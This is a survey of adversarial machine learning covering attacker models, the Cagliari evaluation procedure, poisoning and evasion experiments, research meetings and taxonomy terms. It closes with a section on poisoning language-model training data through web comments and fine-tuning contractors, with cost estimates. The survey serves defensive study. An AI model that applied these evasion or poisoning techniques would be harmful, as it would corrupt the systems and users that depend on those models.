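Researchers advised designers to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, as cryptographers do with encryption algorithms. Anyone could download the source code of the spam filter SpamBayes, for example. Keeping an algorithm's random starting state secret helps only if that state affects the result, and many starting states may produce the same classifier.

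Features are somewhat easier to hide, especially if the designer invented them for a particular task. But many tasks have standard features, such as the words in a document, and an attacker may be able to approximate unusual features with simpler ones.

A defender can most realistically keep the training data secret, because other parts of the system often protect users' information. Even so, spammers know which messages they have sent to a filter, insiders may know much more, and outsiders can learn general facts such as which words are common in email.

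A simulated attack is too pessimistic a test if it assumes the attacker knows more than any real attacker could. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can reconstruct the classifier exactly and design the best attack against it. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend deciding what a realistic attacker could know and measuring how much each piece of information helps the attacker.

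### The Cagliari procedure

Biggio and colleagues turned such considerations into a procedure. The designer begins by describing an attack scenario:

- The goal is a quantity that the attacker tries to maximize, such as the share of spam that gets through. It depends on the type of security violation and on how targeted the attack is.
- Knowledge has five components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and type of classifier, the trained classifier's parameters (such as its word weights), and any feedback it gives on test inputs.
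- Capability has four components: whether the attacker can influence training, whether they can change the proportions of the classes, how many examples of each class they control, and which features they can change and by how much. For instance, a disguised malicious program must still work.
- The attack strategy is the best way to reach the goal with this knowledge and capability. The designer has to specify how the class proportions change, what share of each class the attacker alters, and how.

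The scenario determines the data on which the designer will train and test the classifier. Biggio and colleagues drop the stationarity assumption and give each set its own distribution, so an attack can change either or both. Within a class Y, the distribution of the features X is a mixture of altered and unaltered examples:

$$p(X\mid Y)=p(X\mid Y,A{=}T)\,p(A{=}T\mid Y)+p(X\mid Y,A{=}F)\,p(A{=}F\mid Y)$$

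A is true (T) if the attacker has altered the example and false (F) otherwise. Unaltered examples follow the distribution of the data the designer originally collected. Altered examples can be drawn from a distribution given by a formula, if there is one, or from a pool of simulated attacks.

To generate a training or test set, an algorithm repeats three steps until it has enough examples:

1. Draw a class, malicious or legitimate, according to the class proportions.
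2. Draw whether the attacker has altered the example, according to the share of that class under attack.
3. Draw an example from the matching formula or pool.

If half of all mail is spam and the spammer disguises 20% of that spam, a test set of 1,000 messages will contain about 500 legitimate messages, 400 ordinary spam messages and 100 disguised ones. The designer trains the classifier on the generated training set and measures its performance on the generated test set. If the attack affects only one of the sets, the designer leaves the other unchanged.

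The pool can come from any simulation method, so designers can also use earlier researchers' specialized simulations. Some poisoning attacks, such as the one on the hypersphere detector, require a change to the algorithm because each attack point depends on the current training set. For these attacks, the designer generates the genuine examples first and then adds the attack points one at a time.

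### Three systems under attack

Biggio and colleagues first used the procedure to choose a spam filter. They compared two kinds of linear classifier, a support vector machine and logistic regression, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. They trained the filters on 10,000 emails from a public collection assembled in 2007 and tested them on the next 10,000 in chronological order.

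The simulated spammer knew every word's weight and could add or disguise up to a fixed number of words in each spam message. The best strategy against a linear filter is to start with changes to the words that have the largest weights.

The researchers compared the filters by plotting the share of spam caught against the false-positive rate and taking the area under the curve for false-positive rates up to 10%. A perfect filter scores 0.1, and a filter that catches no spam in this range scores 0. This measure suits spam filtering because users would not accept a filter that blocks more than 10% of legitimate mail.

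All eight filters performed similarly without an attack, so a designer who relied on ordinary testing could have chosen any of them. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates and reached zero when 30 to 50 words per message were changed. Logistic regression with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every strength of attack. The number of words alone cannot explain this, since the support vector machine with the same 20,000 words did worse.

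The second experiment tested a system that checks a person's identity by face and fingerprint. Many people believed that such a system was safer than one with a single check, because an impostor would have to fake both. The data contained face and fingerprint scores from 517 people, with one score per person for a genuine match and 516 for other people claiming to be that person.

In the simulation, each impostor knew whom to impersonate and could fake either the face or the fingerprint, but not both. The researchers simulated a fake by replacing the impostor's score with the genuine person's score, so they did not have to make any fake fingerprints. This method assumes a perfect copy and may therefore overestimate the attacker.

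When set to accept 90% of genuine users, the face and fingerprint system normally accepts one impostor in 1,000. It accepted about 10% of impostors who used a faked face and about 70% of those who used a faked fingerprint. The system combines the two checks by multiplying their likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable a score is for a genuine user than for an impostor. If an excellent fingerprint match has a ratio of 10,000 and a poor face match has a ratio of 1/10, the combined ratio is still 1,000, which favors accepting the impostor. The rule depends on near-perfect fingerprint matches being extremely rare among impostors, which is no longer true once they can copy fingerprints.

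### The better detector that became the worse one

In the third experiment, ordinary testing favored the wrong model. The system was an intrusion detector that learns only from normal network traffic. It describes each packet by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in it. The designer had to choose a parameter γ, which determines how quickly the similarity between two packets falls with the distance between them:

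$$k(x,x')=e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}$$

If the squared distance between two packets is 10, their similarity is about 0.90 when γ is 0.01 but only 0.007 when γ is 0.5. The higher γ therefore lets the detector fit its training data much more closely.

The researchers trained the detector on 20,000 normal packets that a web server had received on one day. They tested it on 20,000 normal packets from the next day, plus 205 malicious ones. The simulated attacker added harmless packets to the training data, giving them the same byte frequencies as the intrusions. An attacker can make such a packet by shuffling the bytes of a real intrusion. The shuffled packet no longer works as an attack, so a conventional detector would not normally remove it.

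Without poisoning, the detector with γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than the one with γ = 0.01. Its performance dropped sharply when the training set contained poisoned packets, and it was the worse of the two once they made up about 1% of the data. The performance of the detector with γ = 0.01 barely changed until their share exceeded 30%.

Biggio and colleagues explain that a detector with a high γ forms a separate peak around each training example. A few poisoned packets are enough to make it accept the region around them, where the real intrusions lie. A detector with a low γ is smoother, and a few outliers have little effect on it. This supports the 2006 advice from Barreno and colleagues to smooth a model to protect it against poisoning.

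They conclude that the designer should give up a little accuracy and choose γ = 0.01 if an attacker could realistically supply more than 1% of the training data. Assuming otherwise would be risky on this server, which received about 340,000 normal packets a day, because 1% of a day's traffic is only about 3,400 packets. The simulation favored the attacker in one respect, because the poisoned packets exactly matched the byte frequencies of the intrusions in the test. But attackers who plan their own intrusions would know what those look like.

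### Reading a security evaluation curve

A security evaluation curve shows a classifier's performance as the attack grows stronger. The horizontal axis might show the number of words a spammer changes or the share of training data that is poisoned. The left end, where the attack strength is zero, shows the result of ordinary testing. The more steeply performance falls from there, the more damage each increase in attack strength does.

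Biggio and Roli illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross. The one that is more accurate without an attack loses accuracy faster, so the other is better against a strong enough attacker. The designer has to decide which attack strengths are plausible. In the intrusion experiment, the curves cross at about 1%, so the choice of detector depends on whether an attacker could exceed that share.

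Each curve also depends on what the simulated attacker knows. Biggio and Roli recommend testing against an attacker with perfect knowledge to find the worst case. For a more realistic test, the simulated attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute classifier, and design attacks against it that may also work on the real one. If the two curves are far apart, the system's security depends heavily on secrecy.

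Roli and colleagues compared attackers with perfect and limited knowledge of a face recognition system that updates its stored image of each user. The stored image was the average of the last five photographs that closely resembled it. An attacker could gradually replace it with their own face by holding printed pictures in front of the camera, each slightly more like the attacker. This took fewer pictures with perfect knowledge than when the attacker began with a photograph of the victim from a social network. In both cases, the attacker had a high chance of being accepted after about half of the pictures, while the victim's chance fell quickly. The published example covers only one attacker and one victim, but in that example secrecy about the stored image only slowed the attack.

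### Attacks that nobody imagined

The main limitation of these tests is that they cover only the attacks the designer thinks of. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that the proactive approach does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the attacker. For example, a designer who tested a text filter against misspelled words in 2004 would not have learned how it handled image spam.

The results of a simulated attack also depend on the data used. Laskov and Kloft's mathematical bounds do not, but they require a complete model of the learner and the attacker, which is hard to build for most real systems. Biggio and colleagues offer only general guidance on simulating attacks, so the designer has to supply the details for each application. A weak simulation can make a system look safer than it is. For linear spam filters, the attacker's best changes to a message are easy to calculate, but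 for more complex classifiers the tester may miss the strongest attack.

Biggio and Roli give an example of a test that would fail in this way. Some malware detectors run a program and monitor what it does. If a tester disguises malicious programs by adding code that never runs, the detector's decisions will not change. The detector would seem perfectly robust, but the tester would have shown only that this disguise doesn't work against it. A useful test simulates an attacker who knows roughly how the detector works and adapts to it.

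This problem is still central in 2026, when developers of large language models routinely attack their own systems before release, a practice known as red teaming. A defense can do well on a fixed list of known attacks, especially if its designers had that list in mind, and still fail against someone who has studied the defense. In an adaptive evaluation, testers therefore design attacks specifically for the defense and revise them after each failure.

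The number of attempts is a measure of an attack's strength. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts and the effort put into them. Even a rate of zero may only mean that the testers stopped too early.

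## Workshops, special issues and seminars, 2006 to 2012

The early frameworks came from a few small groups that published in different fields. Other researchers heard of them partly through two collections of journal papers, a workshop series and a week-long meeting in Germany. Richard Lippmann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory co-edited both collections, and Pavel Laskov of Tübingen helped organize three of the events.

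### Learning as a tool for security

In December 2006, Chan and Lippmann published a special topic, a group of related papers, in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* to show how machine learning could make computer systems more secure. They accepted four of the 19 submissions. Researchers had already held workshops on data mining for security in 2003 and 2004.

Two of the four were the studies of image spam and malicious programs described earlier. In the third, Bratko and colleagues filtered spam with data compression. A compression model built from spam encodes a new spam message in fewer bits than a model built from legitimate mail does, so the filter assigns each message to the class whose model encodes it in fewer bits. One version consistently did better than six open-source spam filters. In the fourth, Wright and colleagues identified the type of traffic on encrypted connections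 from the size and timing of the packets. Their method was right 75% to 100% of the time when each sample contained one type of traffic, and 58% to 87% of the time when types were mixed.

All four papers use learning to defend a system, and none is mainly about attacks on the learner. But Chan and Lippmann ended by calling for research on classifiers that keep working against an opponent. They wrote that an opponent might hide the features a classifier relies on, add features that make an input look normal, or change how common malicious inputs are. The opponent might also do all of this over time to defeat a system that keeps learning. Their list covers both exploratory and causative attacks but doesn't separate them. It cites the *Paragraph* attack on worm signatures but not the taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues published that year. Chan and Lippmann did not know whether any systematic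 approach to the problem existed.

### The NIPS workshop and the special issue

Lippmann and Laskov took up that question in 2007 with the workshop *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security* at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. According to the abstract, they wanted to compare problems across security applications and look for common solutions and theory. They also wanted to "determine if machine learning can indeed work well in adversarial environments", which was still unsettled although many researchers were already applying learning to security problems. The organizers also hoped to interest more of the NIPS community in security.

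The workshop led to a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*. In *CfP*, a call for papers posted to an online group in January, Laskov (2008) wrote that the behavior of learners in adversarial environments was poorly understood. Laskov considered earlier work to be mostly attacks on particular applications and algorithms that were robust in particular scenarios. He therefore asked how an adversary can influence each stage of learning, how much effort evasion or subversion takes, and how much accuracy a defender has to give up for robustness. In 2010, Kloft and Laskov published bounds on poisoning that answer the question about effort for one simple detector.

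Laskov had planned to make final decisions on the papers by August 2008, but the process took much longer. The journal received the article by Barreno and colleagues in April 2008, accepted a revised version in April 2010 and published it that November. Part of the 2010 version of the Berkeley taxonomy therefore predates Laskov and Kloft's 2009 framework.

The issue contained four papers, including the taxonomy. Dekel, Shamir and Xiao described classifiers that tolerate missing or corrupted features, continuing work begun by Globerson and Roweis. Song and colleagues showed that tools for rewriting hostile code could get it past the intrusion detectors and antivirus programs then in use. Abernethy, Chapelle and Castillo proposed a way to detect web pages designed to manipulate search engine rankings.

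The editors, Laskov and Lippmann, introduced the Berkeley taxonomy as a standard one. That was generous for a scheme only four years old, and Laskov had a stake in it, since Huang and colleagues describe his framework with Kloft as an extension of the taxonomy. But the taxonomy had no obvious rival, and the Cagliari group later built its testing procedure on the same three axes.

The editors also argued that the field could make progress because real adversaries are limited in how they can manipulate training and test data, which makes the problems tractable.

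### AISec

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) held its first Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence, known as AISec, on October 27, 2008, in Alexandria, Virginia, alongside its main security conference. The computer science bibliography dblp lists nine papers and two keynotes in its entry for the workshop, *1st AISecCCS 2008* (2008). The Berkeley group contributed a position paper, "Open problems in the security of learning". Judging by their titles, most of the other papers were about using artificial intelligence for security, on subjects such as CAPTCHAs, flooding attacks and the automatic generation of worm signatures.

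The program was still mixed in 2009, when Laskov and Kloft presented their framework as a position paper in Chicago, in a session with two papers on privacy in social networks and one on replacing CAPTCHAs. The meetings were small. ACM's *AISec '09* (2009) lists 24 submissions that year and between 15 and 24 in the other years from 2008 to 2012 for which it gives a count. The organizers accepted nine or ten papers each time. A framework presented there reached people interested in security and learning, but few of them were working on attacks against learners.

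In 2010, Doug Tygar of Berkeley gave an invited talk on the group's secure learning project. Rubinstein (2011) explained in the foreword to *Proceedings of the 4th ACM Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence* that the volume included a written version of the talk as an invited paper. That paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Huang and colleagues, added privacy to the taxonomy, and its title is now the usual name of the field. Its five authors, including Rubinstein, by then worked at Intel, Berkeley, Tübingen and Microsoft.

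The 2011 program also shows the three research groups beginning to merge. The bibliography researchr (2011) lists a paper by Nelson, Biggio and Laskov on the risk factors of learning in adversarial environments. Biggio was at Cagliari and Laskov at Tübingen. Nelson had been a research assistant at Berkeley until 2010 and moved to Tübingen in March 2011, according to a University of Tübingen profile. In 2012, Nelson helped organize AISec and also coordinated the largest meeting of the period.

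### A week at Dagstuhl

Schloss Dagstuhl is a center in Germany that hosts small, invitation-only meetings of computer scientists. From September 9 to 14, 2012, it held a workshop called *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*. Anthony Joseph and Tygar of Berkeley organized it with Laskov of Tübingen and Fabio Roli of Cagliari.

Two publications followed in 2013 under the workshop's title, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*. In the first, a report on the proceedings, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) recorded 22 invited talks, on subjects that included game theory, data sanitization, privacy-preserving learning, measures of security and attackers' use of learning. In the second, a manifesto, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues (2013) noted that there had been little work on learners whose resistance to attack can be proved, and made new formal methods with provable guarantees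 one of their research priorities.

The participants split into three working groups:

- **Learning in computer security:** how security practitioners currently use learning.
- **Secure learning:** how to design learners for settings with an adversary, and what makes this hard.
- **Future applications:** which other fields would benefit from secure learning.

According to the summary in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (2012), a recurring concern during the week was that people were uneasy about machine learning and reluctant to use it in security. The participants concluded that learning methods had to become more transparent and easier to interpret. For example, an operator can read a hand-written rule that raises an alarm, but an alarm from the poisoned traffic monitor shows only that too much of the traffic falls outside the normal directions.

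Konrad Rieck, who attended the workshop, had made a similar point in slides from the Technische Universität Berlin (2011), when Rieck listed transparency and controllability, along with robustness against evasion, among the requirements for learning-based security systems. Rieck also drew the security and learning communities as separate circles and called for research that crossed between them.

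Many participants wanted human operators to guide the learning process, interpret its results and prevent unintended consequences. This could help against poisoning, but checking labels would not be enough, since the labels in a dictionary attack on a spam filter are correct. The operators would have to see how each message changes the filter's word scores.

The participants also asked for a proper definition of a security objective for learning, and for benchmarks for measuring an algorithm's security. Researchers had measured each attack differently, for example by the amount of misclassified mail, the distance a mean had moved or the number of queries, so nobody could use the results to compare the security of different learners. Groups also used different data, which made even two spam filters hard to compare.

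The working group on future applications looked beyond computer security. The manifesto's list includes spam on social media, plagiarism detection, identifying the author of a text, copyright enforcement, sentiment analysis and computer vision, particularly recognizing people by their faces or fingerprints. In each of these applications, someone may gain by misleading a system that learns from data.

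### Who was in the room

Schloss Dagstuhl lists 29 participants, including ten from institutions in Germany, nine from the United States and four from Italy. Ten of the 29 came from Berkeley, Tübingen and Cagliari. Several other participants had worked on the early attacks and defenses, including Lowd, Lippmann, Rubinstein, and Brückner and Scheffer, who had studied the game in which each player has its own cost function.

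Very few practitioners attended. Three participants came from companies (Google, Microsoft and SoundCloud, a music service) and one from Germany's federal office for information security. No company whose main business was antivirus software or spam filtering sent anyone. The discussion of why people distrusted machine learning in security was therefore mostly among researchers, who may have known the reasons secondhand.

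The list also includes none of the researchers behind the attacks on worm signature generators, although one of them, Dawn Song, gave the AISec keynote in 2011. Nor does it include the researchers who soon afterwards showed that small changes to an image can fool deep neural networks.

The Dagstuhl workshop strengthened the existing community. Two years later, three of its participants, Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa and Rubinstein, were among the four editors of researchr's *Proceedings of the 2014 Workshop on Artificial Intelligent and Security Workshop*.

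### What became of the recommendations

Ten years after the first meeting, in July 2022, Laskov and Rieck returned to Dagstuhl to run a seminar with Battista Biggio of Cagliari and Nicholas Carlini of Google. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning* (2022) lists 24 participants. Only five of them had attended in 2012, and nobody came from Berkeley. The group now included several deep learning researchers and someone from the security company NortonLifeLock. The seminar's report gives a fair idea of which 2012 recommendations researchers had followed.

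Researchers had answered the call for interpretability with many methods for explaining a model's predictions, but Rieck listed three problems with these methods in *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues). Different methods can attribute the same prediction to different and often conflicting parts of the input. Some mainly reflect the data, so even a random model may receive a reasonable-looking explanation. An attacker can also manipulate the explanation along with the prediction, so an operator who trusts a model because of its explanations may be misled by both.

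A working group at the seminar, which included Mitrokotsa, complained that most studies of attacks used standard benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR, which contain handwritten digits and small photographs and have little in common with the systems that companies run. The group thought this was because companies rarely open their systems to researchers. Testing one without permission can lead to legal trouble, and getting permission can take months. If an attack works, the company fixes the weakness, so other researchers can't reproduce the result or try to improve on it.

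In *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, Biggio repeats the Cagliari group's earlier point that simulated attacks on the particular system would still be necessary even with better collections of data.

Researchers took up the suggestion to look at computer vision. The same working group described that area as "inflated" with papers on effective attacks, while fields that might attract more real attackers, such as finance, received little attention.

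The recommendations on theory have fared worst. Game-theoretic methods became a recognized defense against evasion, as the 2012 participants had hoped. But the organizers of the 2022 seminar wrote that most defenses were still heuristics without formal guarantees, and that no comprehensive theory of secure learning existed. They also asked whether anyone could formalize robustness against adversaries at all, a problem close to the missing security objective of 2012. The *Call for Papers* for another workshop on machine learning and security also lists the lack of clear formal definitions of security as a problem.

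In 2012 the concern was that people would not trust learning enough to use it in security. In 2022 the working group worried that practitioners who did use learning seemed not to care whether anyone could attack it. Kathrin Grosse reported on interviews with 15 practitioners and a survey of 139. About a third of those interviewed were concerned about attacks on their models, but they often gave the subject far less attention than measures such as access control. Both studies found some real attacks, but these did not seem frequent, so the practitioners' priorities may have been sensible.

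Explanation and trust are still workshop topics in 2026. The call for RAISE's *Workshop on Real-world AI Security and Engineering for Cybersecurity Systems* (2026) lists both, along with evaluation under attack. It also invites negative results and reports from practice that show where academic assumptions fail.

In 2007, Lippmann and Laskov tried to interest the wider machine learning community in the security of machine learning, and it eventually took up the subject. TSRML's *Related Workshops* (2022), a list compiled for a later workshop, includes meetings on security and robustness at major machine learning and computer vision conferences each year from 2019 to 2021. By then, most of the newcomers had learned about the problem from attacks on deep networks.

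## How later taxonomies changed the terms

Researchers who came to the subject through deep learning spoke of adversarial examples, white-box attacks and targeted attacks, while those who had worked on spam filters and intrusion detectors spoke of causative and exploratory attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now the usual reference for definitions. It shares its title with the 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues. The taxonomy retains much of the older scheme, but several terms have changed meaning.

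### From "causative" to "poisoning"

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov defined poisoning as a causative attack that injects specially crafted points into the training data. To make each point, they copied a training example, flipped its label, and moved the copy step by step in whichever direction most increased the classifier's errors on a separate set of data.

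Biggio, Nelson and Laskov defined poisoning as adding points to the training data, which is narrower than "causative", a term that covers any influence over training. Taken literally, their definition excludes the chaff sent to the traffic monitor, which added no new points, but they counted that attack as poisoning anyway. They also wrote that researchers had studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors. That leaves out the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, although Nelson had led the work on it.

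"Poisoning" later came to cover more than "causative" had. Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" for any interference during the training stage and divide it into data poisoning and model poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly, which the Berkeley game does not include. Model poisoning can happen in federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and send updates to a central server, because a compromised participant can send a malicious update.

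Vassilev and colleagues also use the term "clean-label poisoning" for attacks in which the attacker does not control the training labels. For example, an attacker can submit files to a service that collects malware samples, but antivirus software labels them. The dictionary attack fits this definition.

### The breakup of "exploratory"

"Exploratory" covered everything an attacker could do to a finished model. Deep learning gave one part of it a much more famous name. In 2013, by Vassilev and colleagues' account, two groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that fool a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues worked on neural networks that recognize objects in images. They looked for the smallest change δ to an image x that makes the network f assign it to a chosen wrong class t:

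$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)=t$$

The change could be so small that people did not notice it. Szegedy and colleagues called the results "adversarial examples".

The other group, led by Biggio, included Nelson and Laskov. They worked on classifiers that labeled inputs malicious or benign. They changed an input to lower the score by which the classifier judged it malicious, and called this evasion.

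The formula adds a chosen class but is otherwise Lowd and Meek's minimal adversarial cost, with ordinary distance as the cost. Nelson and colleagues proved an exponential bound on queries for this cost, but it does not apply here because both 2013 groups assumed an attacker who can inspect the whole model and calculate which small change helps most.

Many later papers treated the work of Szegedy and colleagues as the start of the field. In the 2018 journal version of their survey, Biggio and Roli called this the primary misconception about adversarial machine learning. They identified the 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues as the field's first seminal work, and pointed out that Matsumoto and colleagues had fooled fingerprint readers with artificial fingers before that. By then the field had far more newcomers than veterans, and Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject in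 two years.

The influential *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), short for "systematization of knowledge", sorted attacks by the phase they target, training or inference (the use of the trained model), and by the three traditional goals of computer security. It kept the older term "exploratory" for attacks that induce wrong outputs at inference, and called those that extract the model itself "oracle" attacks.

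Papernot and colleagues also considered the whole system around the learner. In a self-driving car, for instance, an attacker can interfere with the camera, the software that prepares the image, the model that recognizes the stop sign, or the brakes. Like the Berkeley group, they traced most attacks to a broken stationarity assumption.

They returned to the traditional term "confidentiality" and applied it to both the model and its training data, because a model's parameters can be valuable property. In 2011 Huang and colleagues had defined privacy violations by the harm to a system's users. Vassilev and colleagues keep the word "privacy" but extend it to the theft of model parameters, though they acknowledge that security engineers would normally say "confidentiality".

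"Exploratory" has since dropped out of common use, and its parts have separate names:

- **Evasion** changes an input so that the model misclassifies it.
- **Model extraction** recovers a model's design or parameters, or builds a working equivalent, by sending it queries.
- **Membership inference** determines whether a given record was in the training data. This can be revealing in itself, for instance if the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease.
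- **Data reconstruction** recovers the content of training records.
- **Property inference** estimates a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute.

These distinctions matter in practice because a defense against one attack may do nothing against another. Differential privacy limits membership inference by definition, but it gives no guarantee against model extraction because it protects the training data, not the model.

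### Two meanings of "targeted"

In 2006, the Berkeley group used "targeted attack" to mean an attack aimed at a particular input, such as one spam message. In research on deep networks, the term usually means an attack that aims for a particular wrong output. The second meaning had little use in spam filtering, because a filter with two classes can misclassify a spam message in only one way. A network that distinguishes a thousand kinds of object can misclassify each image in 999 ways, and an attacker may care which one occurs.

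Biggio and Roli gave each idea its own name. Attack specificity concerns the inputs and runs from targeted to indiscriminate, as before. Error specificity concerns the outputs. An error is specific if the attacker wants one chosen class and generic if any wrong class will do. In a footnote, they explained that they did not follow authors who had used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for the outputs, to avoid confusion with the older meaning.

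Suppose an attacker wants to mislead a system that reads road signs. The two choices are independent:

| | Any wrong reading will do (generic error) | One chosen wrong reading (specific error) |
|---|---|---|
| **One chosen sign (targeted)** | The stop sign at one junction passes for some other sign | That stop sign passes for a speed limit sign |
| **Any sign (indiscriminate)** | Any sign in town passes for some other sign | Any sign in town passes for a speed limit sign |

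Berkeley researchers would call the top row targeted, while most deep learning researchers would use the word for the right-hand column. The difference affects how to read a test result, because a system may withstand every attempt to make it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign and still fail to recognize the stop sign.

Usage remained inconsistent after the proposal. Vassilev and colleagues use "targeted" in both senses. It refers to a chosen class when they discuss evasion and to a few chosen inputs when they discuss poisoning. Their glossary defines only "targeted poisoning attack".

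### White, gray and black boxes

The early papers described in words what an attacker knows about the learner. Later authors borrowed the terms "white box" and "black box" for a learner that the attacker can or cannot see into. Biggio and Roli tied these terms to four of the components of attacker knowledge in the Cagliari procedure: the training data D, the features X, the learning algorithm f and the trained parameters w.

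| Setting | Known exactly | Estimated by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| White-box (perfect knowledge) | D, X, f, w | Nothing |
| Gray-box, with substitute data | X, f | D, w |
| Gray-box, with a substitute learner | X | D, f, w |
| Black-box ("zero knowledge") | Nothing | D, X, f, w |

Biggio and Roli thought that "zero knowledge" overstated the attacker's ignorance. For example, anyone who attacks a network that classifies images of animals knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its features are pixels.

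Other labels are just as imprecise. Biggio and Roli list Lowd and Meek's query attack among the pioneering black-box attacks, but Lowd and Meek's spammer knows which features the filter uses, which makes it a gray-box attack in the table above. Vassilev and colleagues describe the poisoning of SpamBayes as a white-box attack by someone who knows the training data and the model, although a word list is enough for the dictionary attack.

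### The NIST taxonomy

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues present their taxonomy as an attempt to unify existing terminology. They separate predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, which produce text or images. Within each group they sort attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The two stages, training and deployment, correspond roughly to the Berkeley influence axis, which classifies attacks by what the attacker can influence rather than by when they occur. The two classifications can differ when a system keeps learning after deployment. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than a day because users had poisoned it. Both systems were still training while in use.

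The three goals for predictive systems are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. The first two have familiar names but divide attacks differently than before. The Berkeley definition of 2010 classified attacks by the type of error they caused. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as forcing a system to work against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants, and an availability breakdown as disrupting other people's timely and reliable access to the system. For poisoning, they mostly distinguish the two by the extent of the damage. Indiscriminate degradation counts as an availability breakdown, while changing the predictions on a few chosen inputs counts as an integrity violation.

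The focused attack on a rival's bid was an availability attack in 2010, but under the 2025 definitions it is targeted poisoning and so violates integrity. Violation and specificity, which were independent axes in 2006, have partly merged. The change makes some sense for models with many classes or free-form output, where "false positive" has no obvious meaning. But Vassilev and colleagues apply it inconsistently. They list the poisoning of detectors that guard industrial plants as an availability attack, although its purpose is to let real attacks pass unnoticed.

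Energy-latency attacks clearly belong to a class that was nearly empty in the Berkeley taxonomy. In these attacks, someone with ordinary access to a model sends inputs that make it use far more computation, which slows it down for others. Barreno and colleagues had imagined a similar attack using spam that contained many images.

For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse enablement. The attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's use, such as training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. They treat this as a single goal because the same techniques often work for different kinds of misuse.

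The Berkeley work seems to have reached NIST largely secondhand. The NIST report's reference list has no entry with Barreno as first author, but it includes the survey by Biggio and Roli, who built their scheme on the Berkeley axes. Some details became inaccurate along the way. Vassilev and colleagues cite Kearns and Li as an early example of evasion, though the malicious errors Kearns and Li studied corrupt the training data. The NIST report also expands RONI, a Berkeley defense, as "Region of Non-Interest" instead of "Reject On Negative Impact".

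### Old terms and new

The table compares the early terms with those in the 2025 NIST taxonomy, except for error specificity, which is Biggio and Roli's term.

| Early term | Present equivalent | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Causative attack | Poisoning | Renamed, and widened to include tampering with the model |
| Exploratory attack | Evasion, model extraction, membership inference and other privacy attacks, energy-latency attacks | Split |
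| Probing | Query access | Renamed |
| Integrity violation | Integrity violation | Kept, with a wider definition |
| Availability violation | Availability breakdown | Renamed, with a different boundary |
| Privacy violation | Privacy compromise | Renamed, and widened to include the model's parameters |
| Targeted or indiscriminate, of inputs | Targeted or availability poisoning | Split by type of attack |
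| None | Targeted or untargeted evasion (error specificity) | Added |
| Full or partial knowledge | White-box, gray-box, black-box | Renamed |
| Correctly labelled attack data, without a name of its own | Clean-label poisoning | Added |
| Causative attack that also controls later inputs | Backdoor poisoning, when the later input carries a planted trigger | Added |
| Data sanitization | Training data sanitization | Kept |
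| None | Misuse enablement | Added |

Some of these terms may soon change again. In November 2026, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) published a draft of a new edition, which is open for comment until December 18. According to a bulletin from NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, and has a separate index for these attacks. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". Its abstract still lists stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge as the ways of sorting attacks.

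## Poisoned and backdoored language models in the early taxonomy

NIST lists backdoor poisoning as a separate kind of attack. The early papers had no name for it, and their learners were far simpler than a language model. Their axes for classifying attacks and their game between attacker and defender still describe much of what happens when someone corrupts a language model's training data.

### How developers train a language model

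A language model predicts the next token of a text, usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers train the model to do this on an enormous collection of text, most of it from the public web. The pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet a useful assistant. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then use feedback, for example by asking people to compare pairs of answers and training the model toward the kind they prefer. Many also add reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

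Pretraining data is the easiest for outsiders to reach, because anyone can publish on the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in a training set. Without posting anything on real sites, they replaced comments in saved copies of pages and ran the copies through the text extraction and filters behind Dolma 3, an openly documented dataset. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, extraction kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters, for a combined chance of about 0.13% per page. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the data would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which commenting software could manage. The estimate may be too high, because saved pages do not show every protection against bots, and other developers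 filter differently.

Fine-tuning data are harder for attackers to reach. But Souly, Rando and colleagues write in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that outside contractors often supply these data, and that attackers could infiltrate a contractor.

### Backdoors and triggers

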